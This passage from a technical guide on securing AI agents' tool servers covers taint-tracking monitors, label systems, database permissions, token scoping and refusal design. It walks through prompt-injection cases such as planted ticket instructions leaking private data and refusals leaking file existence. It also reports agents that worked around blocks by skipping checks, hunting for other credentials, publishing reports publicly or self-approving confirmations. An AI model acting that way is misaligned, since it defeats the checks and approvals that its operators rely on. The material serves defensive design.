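Dongol gives a machine-checked proof that an agent is secure in this sense if, by the first untrusted read, its monitor has permanently withdrawn every tool an injection could call. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call, that secrets and refusals don't affect when the model obeys an injection, and that the agent's plan is fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted. The shop's agent chooses each call as it goes, so the theorem doesn't cover it. As with filters, a monitor that refuses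 everything would count as secure.

### Labels on single values

As the table shows, once the agent has read a customer's record, it can't even tell a courier that a parcel is late. Two designs from 2025 reduce this problem by labelling individual pieces of data instead of the whole conversation.

CaMeL, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, uses two models. One plans the tool calls from the user's request and never receives untrusted text. The other reads that text but can't call tools; it only returns values for the plan to use. Each value carries a record of its origin and permitted recipients, which the software checks before each tool call. FIDES, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues, labels data by trust and confidentiality and checks the labels on each call against a policy.

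When a call uses several values, their labels combine. In simplified form, with *s* for sensitivity and *t* for "trusted", the rule in *Agenra* is:

(*s*₁, *t*₁) ⊔ (*s*₂, *t*₂) = (max(*s*₁, *s*₂), *t*₁ ∧ *t*₂)

The result is as sensitive as the most sensitive input, and trusted only if every input is. An email built only from a public tracking number would stay public and could go to the courier, even if the agent had looked up the customer's address. This works only if the agent refers to stored values and the server fills them in. If the model writes the email itself, the server can't determine which values influenced the text.

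Later work has found gaps in these designs. Dongol points out that in an arrangement like CaMeL's, an injection can't trigger a new call, but it can corrupt the answer that the second model returns. If the shop's plan is to email whatever address the courier's message contains, whoever wrote the message chooses the recipient. Labels also don't track the number of attempts. When *Agenra*'s developers rebuilt one of their tasks on CaMeL's policy engine, they had to add code for the fixed recipient, the number of attempts and the approvals. With those additions, both systems made the right decision in all 384 test cases of the task's steps.

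### *Agenra*

*Agenra* combines labels with limits. Its main example is an agent that may send the public part of a private report to Alice, once. The rules require three things:

- The text of the email comes from a particular tool, which picks out the public fields.
- The recipient is the address that one designated directory lookup returned. If a later lookup returns a different address, the server stops accepting either.
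- The agent makes only one attempt, and a failed attempt counts.

A compiled Lean program checks each call, and its developers also used Lean to prove properties of that program. The proofs don't cover the surrounding Python code, which translates the rules and runs the tools. Checking is fast enough for practical use. Workflows of three to five calls took 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds, about twice as long as with an equivalent Python checker.

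The proofs also cover changes to limits. Widening a rule can block a legitimate task and also permit a forbidden one. Suppose the agent may send one voucher each to customers A and B. The first rule permits one voucher for B, and the second permits one for A. A developer then widens the first rule to cover either customer. If the agent starts with A, the server counts that voucher against the first rule, which now covers A, and no rule is left to permit one for B. The agent can also now send A two vouchers, one under each rule.

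*Agenra* tests whether a change preserves every sequence of calls that used to work. Among 51 changes that its developers wrote, it confirmed all 21 that preserved these sequences and none of the others, typically in about a tenth of a second. A change that preserves old sequences can still be unsafe, so a second program searches for forbidden sequences. With six tools, that search took 0.8 seconds for sequences of up to six events and 154 seconds for up to eight, so it suits only small workflows.

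Trials with real models provide less evidence of *Agenra*'s value. Without a guard, attacks made Qwen send the private report in 15 of 20 runs and Hermes in 1 of 20. *Agenra* reduced both to zero, but so did a simple guard that its developers wrote by hand for this task. In a separate test on GitHub tasks, three configurations of Claude resisted every attack even without a guard. These trials used earlier versions of the rules, which lacked the requirement about where the text comes from.

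### From typed tools to a shell

These systems need information about what each tool does. The shop's developers know that `get_customer` returns private data because they wrote the tool. But with a general shell, the text of a command doesn't reliably show which files it touches.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a November paper mainly from Google DeepMind, illustrates the difference with a three-step example. An agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential file over it, and then repeats the upload with an identical command. A monitor should allow the first upload and refuse the second.

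They wrote rules for this in Dogwood. With typed file tools, the record of a copy names its source and destination, so one rule can refuse the second upload. But the rule looks back at most 24 hours by default, and it misses a copy made through an intermediate file. Each longer chain needs another rule. If there are *m* kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to *k* copies takes

*m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ

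patterns, or 120 for three kinds and four copies. With a general shell, the record contains only the command's text. The rule has to match the earlier command's text, and a different command with the same effect gets past it. A catch-all rule can refuse the upload of any file written after the agent read the confidential one, but it also blocks harmless files.

Tether attaches the label to the file instead. It runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system, observes which files and network addresses the command actually uses, and holds back outgoing requests. When data may have moved from one file to another, the label moves too. Tether makes the changes permanent only if the rules permit them, so one rule covers a chain of any length.

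On recorded runs of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Claude Code's auto mode, running Claude Sonnet 5, caught 91.6% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When Sistla and colleagues gave auto mode Tether's rules in writing, it stopped fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but also caught fewer attacks (89.2%).

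The comparison favours Tether because it excludes runs that use databases or background processes, which Tether can block but not follow, and attacks that are harmful only because of their content, such as malicious code in a file the agent may edit. Sistla and colleagues also refined the rules using runs from the benchmarks, so the false alarm rate may be higher elsewhere. Seventeen of the 74 false alarms came from reads of secret or sensitive files, for example when a broad search opened every file on the machine. Tether can't detect whether the agent used the files that such a search opened.

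### Looking for protected values

A server can also search outgoing text for protected data. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, show why a rule in the prompt isn't enough. They gave five models an invented customer profile and a memo claiming that a form required the customer's age, gender, income and occupation. The models copied at least one of these details into a tool call in 40 of the 90 sessions in which the prompt restricted the use of such details. With the strictest wording, they did so in 8 of 30.

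Their monitor, from August 2026, checks each call's arguments before the tool runs for exact protected values, planted marker values, and the results of conversions that the developer has registered. For example, if the developer registers that an income of $175,000 corresponds to the tier "premium", the monitor can block "premium" in a marketing call and permit it in a financing call.

Dong and colleagues state that the monitor misses arbitrary paraphrases and unregistered calculations. In the shop, it would find "14 Mill Lane" in an email but not "the blue house opposite the mill". The table of states would stop both emails because it doesn't depend on the wording, but it would also stop an email with no customer data. The shop could use the monitor's search in states where the table allows emails, as a quick check for data that reached the agent by a route the marks missed.

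The evidence that the monitor works is limited so far. In two small tests with recorded calls, it blocked all 21 forbidden calls and let through the three permitted ones. Nobody has yet tested it with a live agent.

### What the server has to store

All these rules need state that persists between calls, and since July 2026 MCP has had no session to attach it to. Sessions were already unreliable for this purpose. Alexander (2026) explains in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal that removed them, that clients never agreed on what a session was. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one from launch until the user closed the program. A limit of three refunds per session would have had no effect in ChatGPT, and in a desktop program it would have counted refunds across several conversations.

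The shop therefore has to choose its own key for each kind of record:

| Rule | What the server stores | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Refund limit | Time and amount of each request | The customer, and the whole shop |
| Required lookup | What the lookup returned, and when | The conversation |
| Taint tracking | The two marks | The conversation |

The agent must not be able to choose the key. In Amazon's hosted version of Dogwood, the caller supplies the session ID, and AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that starting a new session starts a new count. Starting a new session would also remove the marks, although the private data would still be in the model's input. A handle that the model can request from the server has the same weakness. The shop's login system could instead put a conversation number into the token it issues for each chat. The server would then rely on the client not to continue an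 old conversation under a new token.

Model Context Protocol lists as an advantage that copies of a server no longer need shared storage. But a server whose rules cover several calls still needs it, because otherwise each copy would count only its own refunds. InfoQ adds that the log needs trustworthy times and authenticated entries, and that one customer's history must never reach another customer. The log also needs a deletion date because it contains private data. Changing the rules can also cause problems. When an operator adds or updates a rule about history in Amazon's system, all open sessions end, and new ones start with an empty history.

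Because earlier calls can't change the tool list, `email_partner` stays on it after the shop withdraws the tool, and the server refuses the call.

These rules don't cover what happens on other servers. If the agent reads the customer's record from the shop's server and sends the email through a separate mail server, the shop's server records only the read. The shop's server also doesn't add the "untrusted" mark when the agent reads a malicious web page through a browser tool or when a customer types an address into the chat.

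A gateway in front of all the servers can keep a common record, as long as the agent has no credential that lets it bypass the gateway. Even then, the record can stop partway. For example, Amazon's rules follow an agent only within one account and one region, and any outside component along the way has to pass on a token. A server without such a gateway can treat every conversation as private and untrusted from the start. For the shop, that would mean replacing `email_partner` with fixed templates.

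### What the proofs leave open

In *Agenra*'s own example, the checker works exactly as proved but allows an unsafe email because a rule is missing. The rules required the email's text to come from the tool that picks out public fields, but no rule restricted what went into that tool. An agent could give it an attacker's text and send the result to Alice. One more rule closes the gap, but *Agenra*'s developers accept that their monitor "enforces only what the application declares".

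The proofs in *Tether* cover the rules but not the software that observes each command. When Sistla and colleagues had a model attack an early version, 40% of its attempts succeeded, partly because the software missed one way of linking files. After two rounds of repairs, none of that model's attacks succeeded.

Labels can be wrong too. If the shop's developers forget that order notes sometimes contain phone numbers and don't mark the notes as private, the server will follow its table and still let the agent email the numbers to a stranger. No proof about the table would reveal this error. The shop could find such errors by regularly searching its sent emails for customers' phone numbers and addresses, since every match points to a missing rule, a wrong label or a route that the server doesn't check.

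## Permissions beneath the server

A server can refuse only the calls that reach it. The shop's server may reject every attempt to delete an order, but if a developer has left the database password on the agent's machine, an agent with a terminal can log in to the database and delete the order there. An agent can also bypass the server through a second tool or a stray credential like the token at PocketOS. All these routes end at the backend, so a rule that the backend enforces applies to them all.

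AWS illustrates this on its security blog with S3, its file storage service. The MCP servers that AWS runs for customers mark every request they pass on, and a customer can set S3 to refuse deletions that carry the mark. With that rule in place, an agent that tries to delete a file through the MCP server gets an error. If it runs the equivalent command in a terminal, the request has no mark, and S3 deletes the file. If the agent's role has no permission to delete files, both attempts fail. AWS advises developers to assume that an agent may use any permission it has, whatever they intended the permission for.

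### A database role for the query tool

The shop's server logs in to its Postgres database under a role, which is an account with its own permissions. For the query tool, the shop could create this one:

```sql
CREATE ROLE shop_agent LOGIN;
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE shop TO shop_agent;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO shop_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON products, order_items TO shop_agent;
GRANT SELECT (order_id, customer, status, ordered_on)
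    ON orders TO shop_agent;
```

The database role can read two tables and four columns of a third, `orders`. It can't read the delivery addresses in `orders`. According to PostgreSQL's *Privileges*, other roles can't access a new table until someone grants them access, so these permissions work as an allowlist.

Suppose the server's filter misses a dangerous statement. The database then decides what happens:

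| Statement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Change a price, or add or delete an order | Fails | The role may only read |
| Empty a whole table | Fails | This needs a privilege of its own |
| Alter or drop a table | Fails | Only the owner or a superuser may do this |
| Read the customers' passwords | Fails | The role has no access to that table |
| Read every column of `orders` | Fails | The role may read only four of them |
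| Read a file or start a program on the database's machine | Fails | Postgres reserves this for superusers and a few special roles |
| Create a temporary table | Runs by default | Every role may do this until someone revokes the right |
| Call a function that the shop's developers wrote | Runs by default | The same |
| Run a query that takes an hour | Runs | Permissions don't limit time |

Functions are the most dangerous of the remaining gaps. Postgres normally runs a function with the caller's permissions, but a function marked "security definer" runs with its owner's permissions. If the shop has such a function for cancelling orders, a `SELECT` that calls it cancels an order, even though the role can't change the table. The shop should revoke everyone's right to run its functions and grant it only where a program needs it. It also has to change the default, or everyone will be able to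 run the next function it creates.

AWS considers a minimal role like this "the strongest control" for its own Postgres server. It warns against connecting as a superuser or as the master user of a database cluster, because these accounts can read stored credentials and end other users' sessions. For read-only use, it recommends granting little more than the role above has, and making the role's transactions read-only.

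A read-only transaction in Postgres can't change ordinary tables, create or drop anything, or grant permissions, according to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* documentation. This is a useful second barrier in case somebody grants the role too many permissions. But read-only mode is only a default for the role, and a session can switch it off, so it can't replace withholding those permissions from the role.

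### Row-level security

The role can still read every customer's orders. With row-level security, Postgres also decides which rows a role may see:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders FOR SELECT
    USING (customer = current_user);
```

`current_user` is the name of the role running the query. Each customer needs a separate role, which can inherit its permissions from `shop_agent`. The server checks the customer's token and logs in to the database under that customer's role. Postgres tests the policy's condition on each row before the query's own conditions, except that functions known not to leak data may run first. If a table has row-level security but no policy, roles subject to it see no rows. The `order_items` table needs a similar policy, because otherwise customers could see what others have bought.

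Many applications avoid creating thousands of roles by using one shared role and storing the customer's number in a session setting, which the policy reads. This is risky for a tool that accepts SQL, because a query can call a function that changes the setting. A shop that doesn't want a role for every customer could limit the query tool to products and use a separate, narrow tool to look up orders.

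Row-level security usually hides rows without reporting an error. In an example from PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies*, the user Alice tries to change the administrator's name, and the database reports zero updated rows. An agent might conclude that the row doesn't exist. If an employee's agent requests total sales for May under a role that can see only some orders, it gets a figure that is too low and no warning. Postgres has a setting that raises an error instead of filtering rows. The documentation recommends it for backups, and it would suit sales reports too.

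Superusers and roles with a special attribute always bypass the policies, and a table's owner normally does too. The policies also don't apply to the command that empties a whole table, so the server's role must not have the privilege to use it.

### The confused deputy

In the 1970s, the computing company Tymshare had a compiler that recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system allowed it to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user asked the compiler to save debugging output and gave the billing file's name, the compiler overwrote the billing records, although the user had no permission to access them.

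Hardy calls this a "nearly true story" in *The Confused Deputy*. The compiler had two sources of authority, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because the directory contained other sensitive files and some users had legitimate access to it. Hardy's solution is to use capabilities instead of names. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and no ordinary user had one for the billing file.

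A tool server can become a confused deputy when it acts under its own account. Willison (2025) describes a demonstration by the security company General Analysis, in which a developer's coding agent read support tickets through Supabase's MCP server. The database had row-level security, but the server used an account that bypassed it. A customer could plant instructions in a ticket and have the agent read a private table with the developer's access. According to Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), the agent then wrote the data into a field the attacker could see.

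The shop therefore has to decide whose identity the backend sees on each call:

| Identity | What limits the call | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The server's own account | The server's checks | One missing check opens everything the account can reach |
| The user | The user's permissions | The agent can do everything the user can |
| The agent, acting for a named user | Both sets of permissions | The backend may not support it |

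The customer's own role is the best choice for the query tool. The refund tool can't use that role because customers have no accounts with the payment provider, so the server has to use the shop's key. The server is therefore still a deputy and must check the customer's token and the order on every call. An employee's agent is a different case because the employee may have permission to delete records that no agent should delete. Anthropic leaves open whether agents should have their own identities or inherit the user's permissions, and suggests the answer may be a mixture.

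The server first has to know who is calling. Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, points out that MCP alone doesn't identify the user who started a request. An access token can identify the user, but under the Model Context Protocol (2025) rules, authorisation was optional and local servers were supposed to take their credentials from the environment they run in. On a developer's computer, those credentials may well belong to an administrator.

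Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from forwarding the customer's token to the backend and requires a separate token for the backend. If the backend accepted the token that the client holds, the client could call the backend directly and bypass all the server's checks and rate limits. The backend's logs could also show the wrong sender.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses "confused deputy" for one specific case. An MCP server that connects to another company's API may use a single client ID there for all its clients. Once a user has approved that ID, the other company's login page may store the approval and skip the prompt next time. An attacker can then register a new client with the MCP server, get the user to click a link, and gain access that the user never approved. The MCP server can prevent this by asking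 the user to approve each new client before it forwards the request.

### Narrower tokens

A token can be limited in where it works and in what it allows. At PocketOS, either limit would have prevented the deletion.

Abdelwahab lists Railway's tokens from broadest to narrowest. They limit access to an account, a workspace or a project, and a project token can be restricted to one environment. For outside applications, Railway also offers OAuth access with permissions that the user selects. When connecting to Railway's remote MCP server, the user picks the workspaces and projects. The server uses short-lived tokens, so no long-lived token has to be stored in a file.

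On AWS, a server can request temporary credentials for each tool call and attach a session policy, which narrows them further. A company can also set upper limits for a role and for all its accounts. An action has to pass all four:

allowed = role ∩ session policy ∩ role's upper limit ∩ company's limit

Adding a session policy can therefore only remove permissions. If the shop's role may read and delete invoices, the server can request credentials that let the invoice tool read them but not delete them. But any program with access to the original role can request credentials without the session policy. The server therefore has to keep that role's credentials away from the agent, and the role should allow only actions whose misuse the shop could tolerate.

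### Cloud rules that name MCP tools

Cloud providers now let administrators write rules about MCP calls. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* describes a deny policy that blocks every tool without a read-only label across a project, a folder or a whole organisation. The policy treats an unlabelled tool as one that writes. Administrators can also block a tool by name or by the client that calls it.

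Google Cloud documents several limits. The most important is that it checks these attributes only for the permission to call MCP tools, so the rule doesn't stop a program that calls the same Google service directly. The attributes also can't control the MCP server for Resource Manager, the service that organises a customer's projects. Rules about clients can only prohibit, so approving one client means banning all the others. Like other rules based on annotations, the read-only rule depends on correct labels.

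AWS checks permissions in the service that receives the request. Its managed MCP servers add a tag to each request, and callers can't forge it because the servers add it. A company that runs its own MCP server has to write code that adds a similar tag, then trust that nobody has altered that code.

Such rules can also stop working when the provider changes its system. AWS used to have separate permissions for calling its MCP server, which customers could deny. AWS now says those denials "no longer have any effect" and tells customers to use the marks instead. A customer who missed this change would still see the old denial in their settings. The shop should therefore regularly try a forbidden call through each route and check that it fails.

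### Deletion that takes time

Some agents need permission to delete things. The backend can then delay deletion and make it reversible, as Railway did with the 48-hour delay it added after the PocketOS incident. The delay protects a storage volume, but not the rows of a database on it. If an agent deletes all of a shop's orders with an SQL statement, the shop needs a backup to recover them.

Backups help only if the agent can't delete them too. In the forum thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, Railway announced that it was separating backups from volumes, so that deleting a volume can't also delete its backups. A customer in the same thread suggested storing backups in a Railway file storage bucket, but noted that deleting the whole project would delete the bucket too. The shop could keep copies under a separate account with a different credential. Backups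 don't help against a leak, because restoring a file can't undo someone having read it.

### The approved domain

Network rules are another kind of permission beneath a server, and a list of approved domains can allow more than it appears to. Cowork's filter let a user's files reach an attacker's account because the list included Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs to work.

Anthropic now describes each entry on the list of allowed domains as a grant of every function available at that domain, though it had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. In this case, one of those functions was uploading files to anybody's account. The shop would have the same problem if it let an invoice tool reach a cloud provider's storage domain, because an attacker can open an account there as easily as the shop can. For this reason, AWS offers rules that let a company limit access to only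 its own resources.

Anthropic put the proxy that now stops such uploads inside Cowork's virtual machine, because every request there comes from Cowork and any key other than the machine's own must have come from outside. A rule can work only where the information it depends on is available, and this one depends on knowing where a request came from. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

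A filter Anthropic had written itself failed, while the standard software that isolates the virtual machine held up. The shop would probably do better to use its database's permissions and its cloud provider's network controls than to write replacements.

### Sandboxes around the tool's code

A tool's own code can also do more than it should. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that writes a file and also sends the file's size to an outside metrics service, which the tool's description doesn't mention. A sandbox around the whole server could block network access, but it would do so for every tool and every user.

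The Brown University group combines two methods. Before anyone uses a tool, a program analyses its code and lists its possible effects, such as writing files or using the network. This analysis can't determine which file a call will write to, because the agent supplies the path later. The tool's developer therefore wraps each such operation in a small sandbox, which receives rules for the current call and checks the actual path against them. The analysis also verifies that the developer hasn't left out a sandbox or altered its rules. If it finds an unprotected effect that the rules don't allow, the client refuses the call.

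Adam and colleagues tested this on three recorded coding sessions. Each had a harmless version that should run and a harmful one that should fail:

| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox for the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Analysis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

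Three sessions can show how the design works but are too few to show how often it fails, and the test relied on the right rules already existing for each call. The prototype handles only tools written in Rust. Its analysis can't follow a call into a database, a shell command or a web service. Its network rules distinguish only domains, so it can't tell reading a social media post from publishing one, a weakness Cowork's filter also had. A remote server would also have to prove that it runs the code that was analysed.

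For tools that the shop wrote itself, a container that can reach only the database and the payment provider is a simpler start.

### Whether permissions are too coarse

A common objection is that permissions can't express business rules. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, from the authorisation company Permit.io, argues that a valid token establishes what a caller may do in general, but not whether a particular call should go ahead. Permit.io sells software for making that second decision, but the distinction is real. The same permission covers an $18.50 refund and a $500 one.

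Databases can be more precise than this suggests, though. In PostgreSQL's example, Alice may change her own record but can set one of its fields only to five listed values. The shop can even put its most important refund rule into the `orders` table:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders
    ADD CHECK (refunded_cents + pending_cents <= paid_cents);
```

The refund tool reserves the money in this table before it contacts the payment provider. If a bug in the tool's check lets a $500 refund through, the constraint blocks the reservation and the server never sends the payment request. The tool should use a separate role that can update the refund columns but can't change `paid_cents`, since raising that number would defeat the constraint. The constraint doesn't stop an agent that has found the payment provider's key.

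More precise permissions are harder to get right. Policies that consult other tables can briefly be wrong. PostgreSQL's documentation describes an administrator who lowers a user's clearance and adds a secret to a row in the same transaction. If the user's query is already waiting for that row, it still passes under the old clearance. Rules can also become too complicated. At Tymshare, the conditions under which a program could open a file grew to include fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy recalls that each new permission made some secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke a legitimate one.

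The objection therefore justifies keeping the server's checks, but not giving the server a powerful account. The 60-day refund period may change with the next sale, so the refund tool should check it, along with whether the customer has sent a photo of the mug. The rule that an order's refunds can't exceed what the customer paid will probably hold for as long as the shop exists, so the database can enforce it without much upkeep.

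## What the agent is told after a refusal, and when a person decides

When the server stops a $500 refund, the agent still has to answer the customer. It may correct the amount, give up, ask for help or look for another way to send the money. Its choice depends partly on what the server returns.

### Two kinds of error

The Model Context Protocol has two ways to report that a tool call failed:

| | Protocol error | Tool execution error |
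|---|---|---|
| Typical causes | Unknown tool, malformed message, fault in the server | Value out of range, broken business rule, failed request to the backend |
| Form | An error code with a short message | An ordinary result marked `isError: true` |
| Main reader | The client | The model |

A client can choose whether to pass protocol errors to the model. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for the official TypeScript SDK, assumes that the model never reads them.

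The June 2025 specification was unclear about how to classify bad arguments. It listed "invalid arguments" under protocol errors and "invalid input data" under tool execution errors. In August, *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025) proposed treating them all as tool execution errors.

The proposal's example is a tool that books flights and accepts only future dates. The tool's schema can check a date's format but not whether the date is in the future. The code editor Cursor often sent dates from the previous year. Because the model never received the reason for the error, it repeated the same call three times. If the tool replies that dates must be in the future and includes today's date, the model can correct the next call. The proposal is now part of the standard.

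The shop's refund limit is a rule of the same type, since the schema doesn't contain the amount left on an order. The server should therefore return the refusal as a tool execution error.

### Wording a refusal

A poor refusal of the $500 refund might look like this:

```json
{
  "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "Refund failed." }],
  "isError": true
}
```

The agent can't tell from this whether it broke a rule or the connection dropped. It may repeat the call or try a more general tool, as GPT-5.2 often did after temporary errors in the tests by Yang and colleagues. A better refusal would be:

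```json
{
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "No money moved. You requested $500.00, but this order has $18.50 left to refund. Check what the customer is owed before you call again. If it is more than $18.50, pass the case to staff."
  }],
  "isError": true
}
```

The first sentence keeps the agent from telling the customer that the money is on its way. The message includes a request to check the amount because agents can treat a limit as a suggested amount. If the agent meant to refund $5 for a scratch but typed $50, and the message gave only the $18.50 maximum, the agent might request $18.50 next, which the server would allow.

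Different refusals call for different reactions:

| Message | Likely reaction |
|---|---|
| "This order has $18.50 left to refund." | Correct the call |
| "The 60-day refund period has ended. Another call will not change this." | Stop and tell the customer |
| "An employee has to approve refunds to a bank account." | Ask a person |
| "This tool is not allowed to do that." | Look for a tool that is |

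The refusal message becomes part of the model's input, so the server should build it from fixed sentences and its own figures. If the message quoted an order note, an instruction planted in the note could reach the agent.

Developers can also reveal internal details by accident. When a tool's code fails unexpectedly, the TypeScript kit sends the exception's text to the model, according to Model Context Protocol. An exception from a database may contain table names or part of a query. The shop's code should catch such exceptions, write the details to its own log and send the agent a fixed message.

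### What a refusal gives away

A more detailed refusal can disclose more information. In the guide's example, a tool that can't find a note lists the notes that do exist so that the model can pick the right one. If the shop's server did this with orders, it could give the agent other customers' order numbers. Even the message "this order belongs to another customer" confirms that the order exists. The refund tool avoids this by searching only the caller's own orders and replying "no such order" whether the order belongs to someone else or doesn't exist.

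Using the same wording for every refusal doesn't always hide the reason. The shop refuses refunds on orders under investigation for fraud, so a customer who is refused on a recent order with money left to refund can work out that the order is being investigated. The shop could send these requests to staff, together with large refunds and a random sample of ordinary ones, and use the same message for all of them.

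Small disclosures also add up. With *k* yes-or-no answers, an agent can distinguish up to 2ᵏ possibilities. Three answers distinguish at most eight, and fourteen are enough to find a secret number between 1 and 10,000.

In April 2026, *Causality Laundering* described how an attacker could use such leaks. A planted instruction tells the agent to read a protected file, and the server refuses in a way that shows the file exists. The agent then emails this fact to the attacker. Ordinary taint tracking misses the leak because no tool returned protected data. The paper also cites evidence that agents can infer from blocked actions alone that someone is monitoring them.

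The paper proposes a monitor that records each refused call and checks whether the agent's next call is linked to it. If so, the monitor refuses that call too. In a test with three staged attacks, one of which exploited a refusal, the monitor blocked all three and took less than a millisecond per decision. A simpler monitor, which checked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the session, blocked none.

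This is weak evidence, because each attack was designed around a feature that the simpler monitor lacked. The test also didn't measure false refusals, which could be frequent. As described, the monitor would refuse the agent's corrected refund just because it came right after a refusal, so explaining the mistake would achieve little. The monitor can also miss a leak that happens several calls later.

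The shop could use the idea more narrowly by adding a "refused" mark to its table of states and withdrawing only `email_partner` after a refusal that concerned protected data. The mark would last until the conversation ended, so the agent couldn't get the tool back by waiting a few calls. `issue_refund` would still accept a corrected amount.

### Agents that keep trying

According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that when Claude acted in unintended ways on live websites, it mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

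Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives earlier examples, adapted from the company's incident log. After a deployment failed a preliminary check, one agent retried with an option that skips the check. Another agent got a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials.

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way without working around the block. The model may ignore this instruction, so after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the process.

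A tool server can stop accepting an agent's calls, though it can't stop the agent's process. After three refused refunds on an order, for example, the shop's server could refuse all further refunds on that order until an employee has looked at it. The server should count refusals per order, so that the agent can't reset the count by starting a new conversation. Allowing no retries would be too strict, because some refusals are mistakes. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's tests, and after such a mistake the agent can usually carry on with just one retry.

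Repeated refusals should also alert staff, but a single one usually shouldn't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto contain at least one block, so staff would soon ignore an alert for every block. If an agent repeats the same call unchanged, there may be a bug or the refusal message may be unclear. If it keeps changing the arguments slightly, it may be looking for a gap in the check.

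The server also shouldn't offer a less protected way to do the same thing. In one case at Anthropic, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt. An agent might try something similar if the shop's server refused a refund but had an unchecked tool for issuing vouchers. Every tool that gives a customer money or credit should count against the same remaining amount, and none should have an argument that skips the check.

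### How a server asks for approval

A person has to decide the cases that the server can't. For example, when a customer has closed their card, the shop's staff send the refund to a bank account instead. An employee might have an agent prepare the transfer with a tool called `refund_to_bank`, which needs the employee's approval.

Servers often used to keep a connection open while a person decided, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Under the July 2026 specification, the server ends its response and continues when the client repeats the call. With the procedure in Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the transfer could work like this:

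1. The agent calls `refund_to_bank`, and the server runs its usual checks.
2. If the call passes, the server returns a result of the type `input_required`. It contains a question for the user and a string called `requestState`.
3. The client shows the user the question.
4. The client repeats the call and adds the user's answer and the unchanged string.
5. The server verifies the string, runs its checks again and makes the transfer.

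The client could alter the string, so the server has to treat it as if an attacker had written it. If the string affects what the server permits, the server must protect it, for example with a cryptographic signature, and reject any string that fails verification. The official Python kit seals and verifies it automatically, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*. Before signing, the string for the transfer might contain:

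```json
{
  "user": "staff-17",
  "tool": "refund_to_bank",
  "arguments_digest": "9f2c61d0...",
  "expires": "2026-12-05T14:10:00Z",
  "approval_id": "ap-5521"
}
```

The digest is a short fingerprint of the arguments, and it changes if any of them change. Without it, the employee could approve $18.50 for the customer's account, and the agent could then repeat the call with $500 or another account number. The specification recommends a digest of the "salient parameters". For a payment, these include at least the order, the amount and the account.

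Auto mode also defines consent too loosely. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague request or an earlier approval as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

A signed approval could still be used twice, so the server has to store the approval number and mark it as used in the same database transaction that reserves the money. It also repeats its checks in step 5, because somebody else may have refunded the order while the employee was deciding.

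### A channel the agent can't write to

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes two ways to ask the user. In one, form mode, the client displays a form and puts the answer into the repeated call. The word `accept` in that call shows only that the client sent it. An agent that obtains the client's token could send the same message without asking anyone. Models may well do this if they can, since in one test by Yao and colleagues they usually filled in a confirmation argument themselves.

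In URL mode, the server supplies the address of a web page. If the user agrees, the client opens the page in a way that doesn't let the client or the model read it or see what the user enters. The user logs in and approves the transfer there, so the decision goes directly to the server. The client still returns `accept`, but this means only that the user agreed to open the page, so the server has to look up the actual decision in its own records.

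The address must not log anyone in by itself, or the agent could use it to approve its own request. The server also has to check that the person who opens the page is the one whose agent made the request, since one user could trick another into opening the link. These precautions don't help if the agent controls a browser in which the employee is already logged in. For large transfers, the shop could require a second confirmation on the employee's phone.

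The approval page should take the order, amount and account holder from the shop's records, not from the agent's explanation, which may be wrong or manipulative. Auto mode similarly hides the agent's messages from its classifier so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action.

Both modes send the question to the client's user. In the shop's customer chat, that is the customer, who would approve their own refund. The server should instead put the request in a queue on the staff website and tell the agent that a decision is pending. Once an employee approves the request, the server can pay the refund without another call from the agent.

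A user can accept, decline, or cancel by closing the question without deciding. The server should allow the transfer only if the user accepts. Some clients don't support these questions, in which case the server should refuse the call.

### How carefully people review

Users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts in Anthropic's May 2026 figures, and 97% by August. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these high approval rates don't prove that users were careless.

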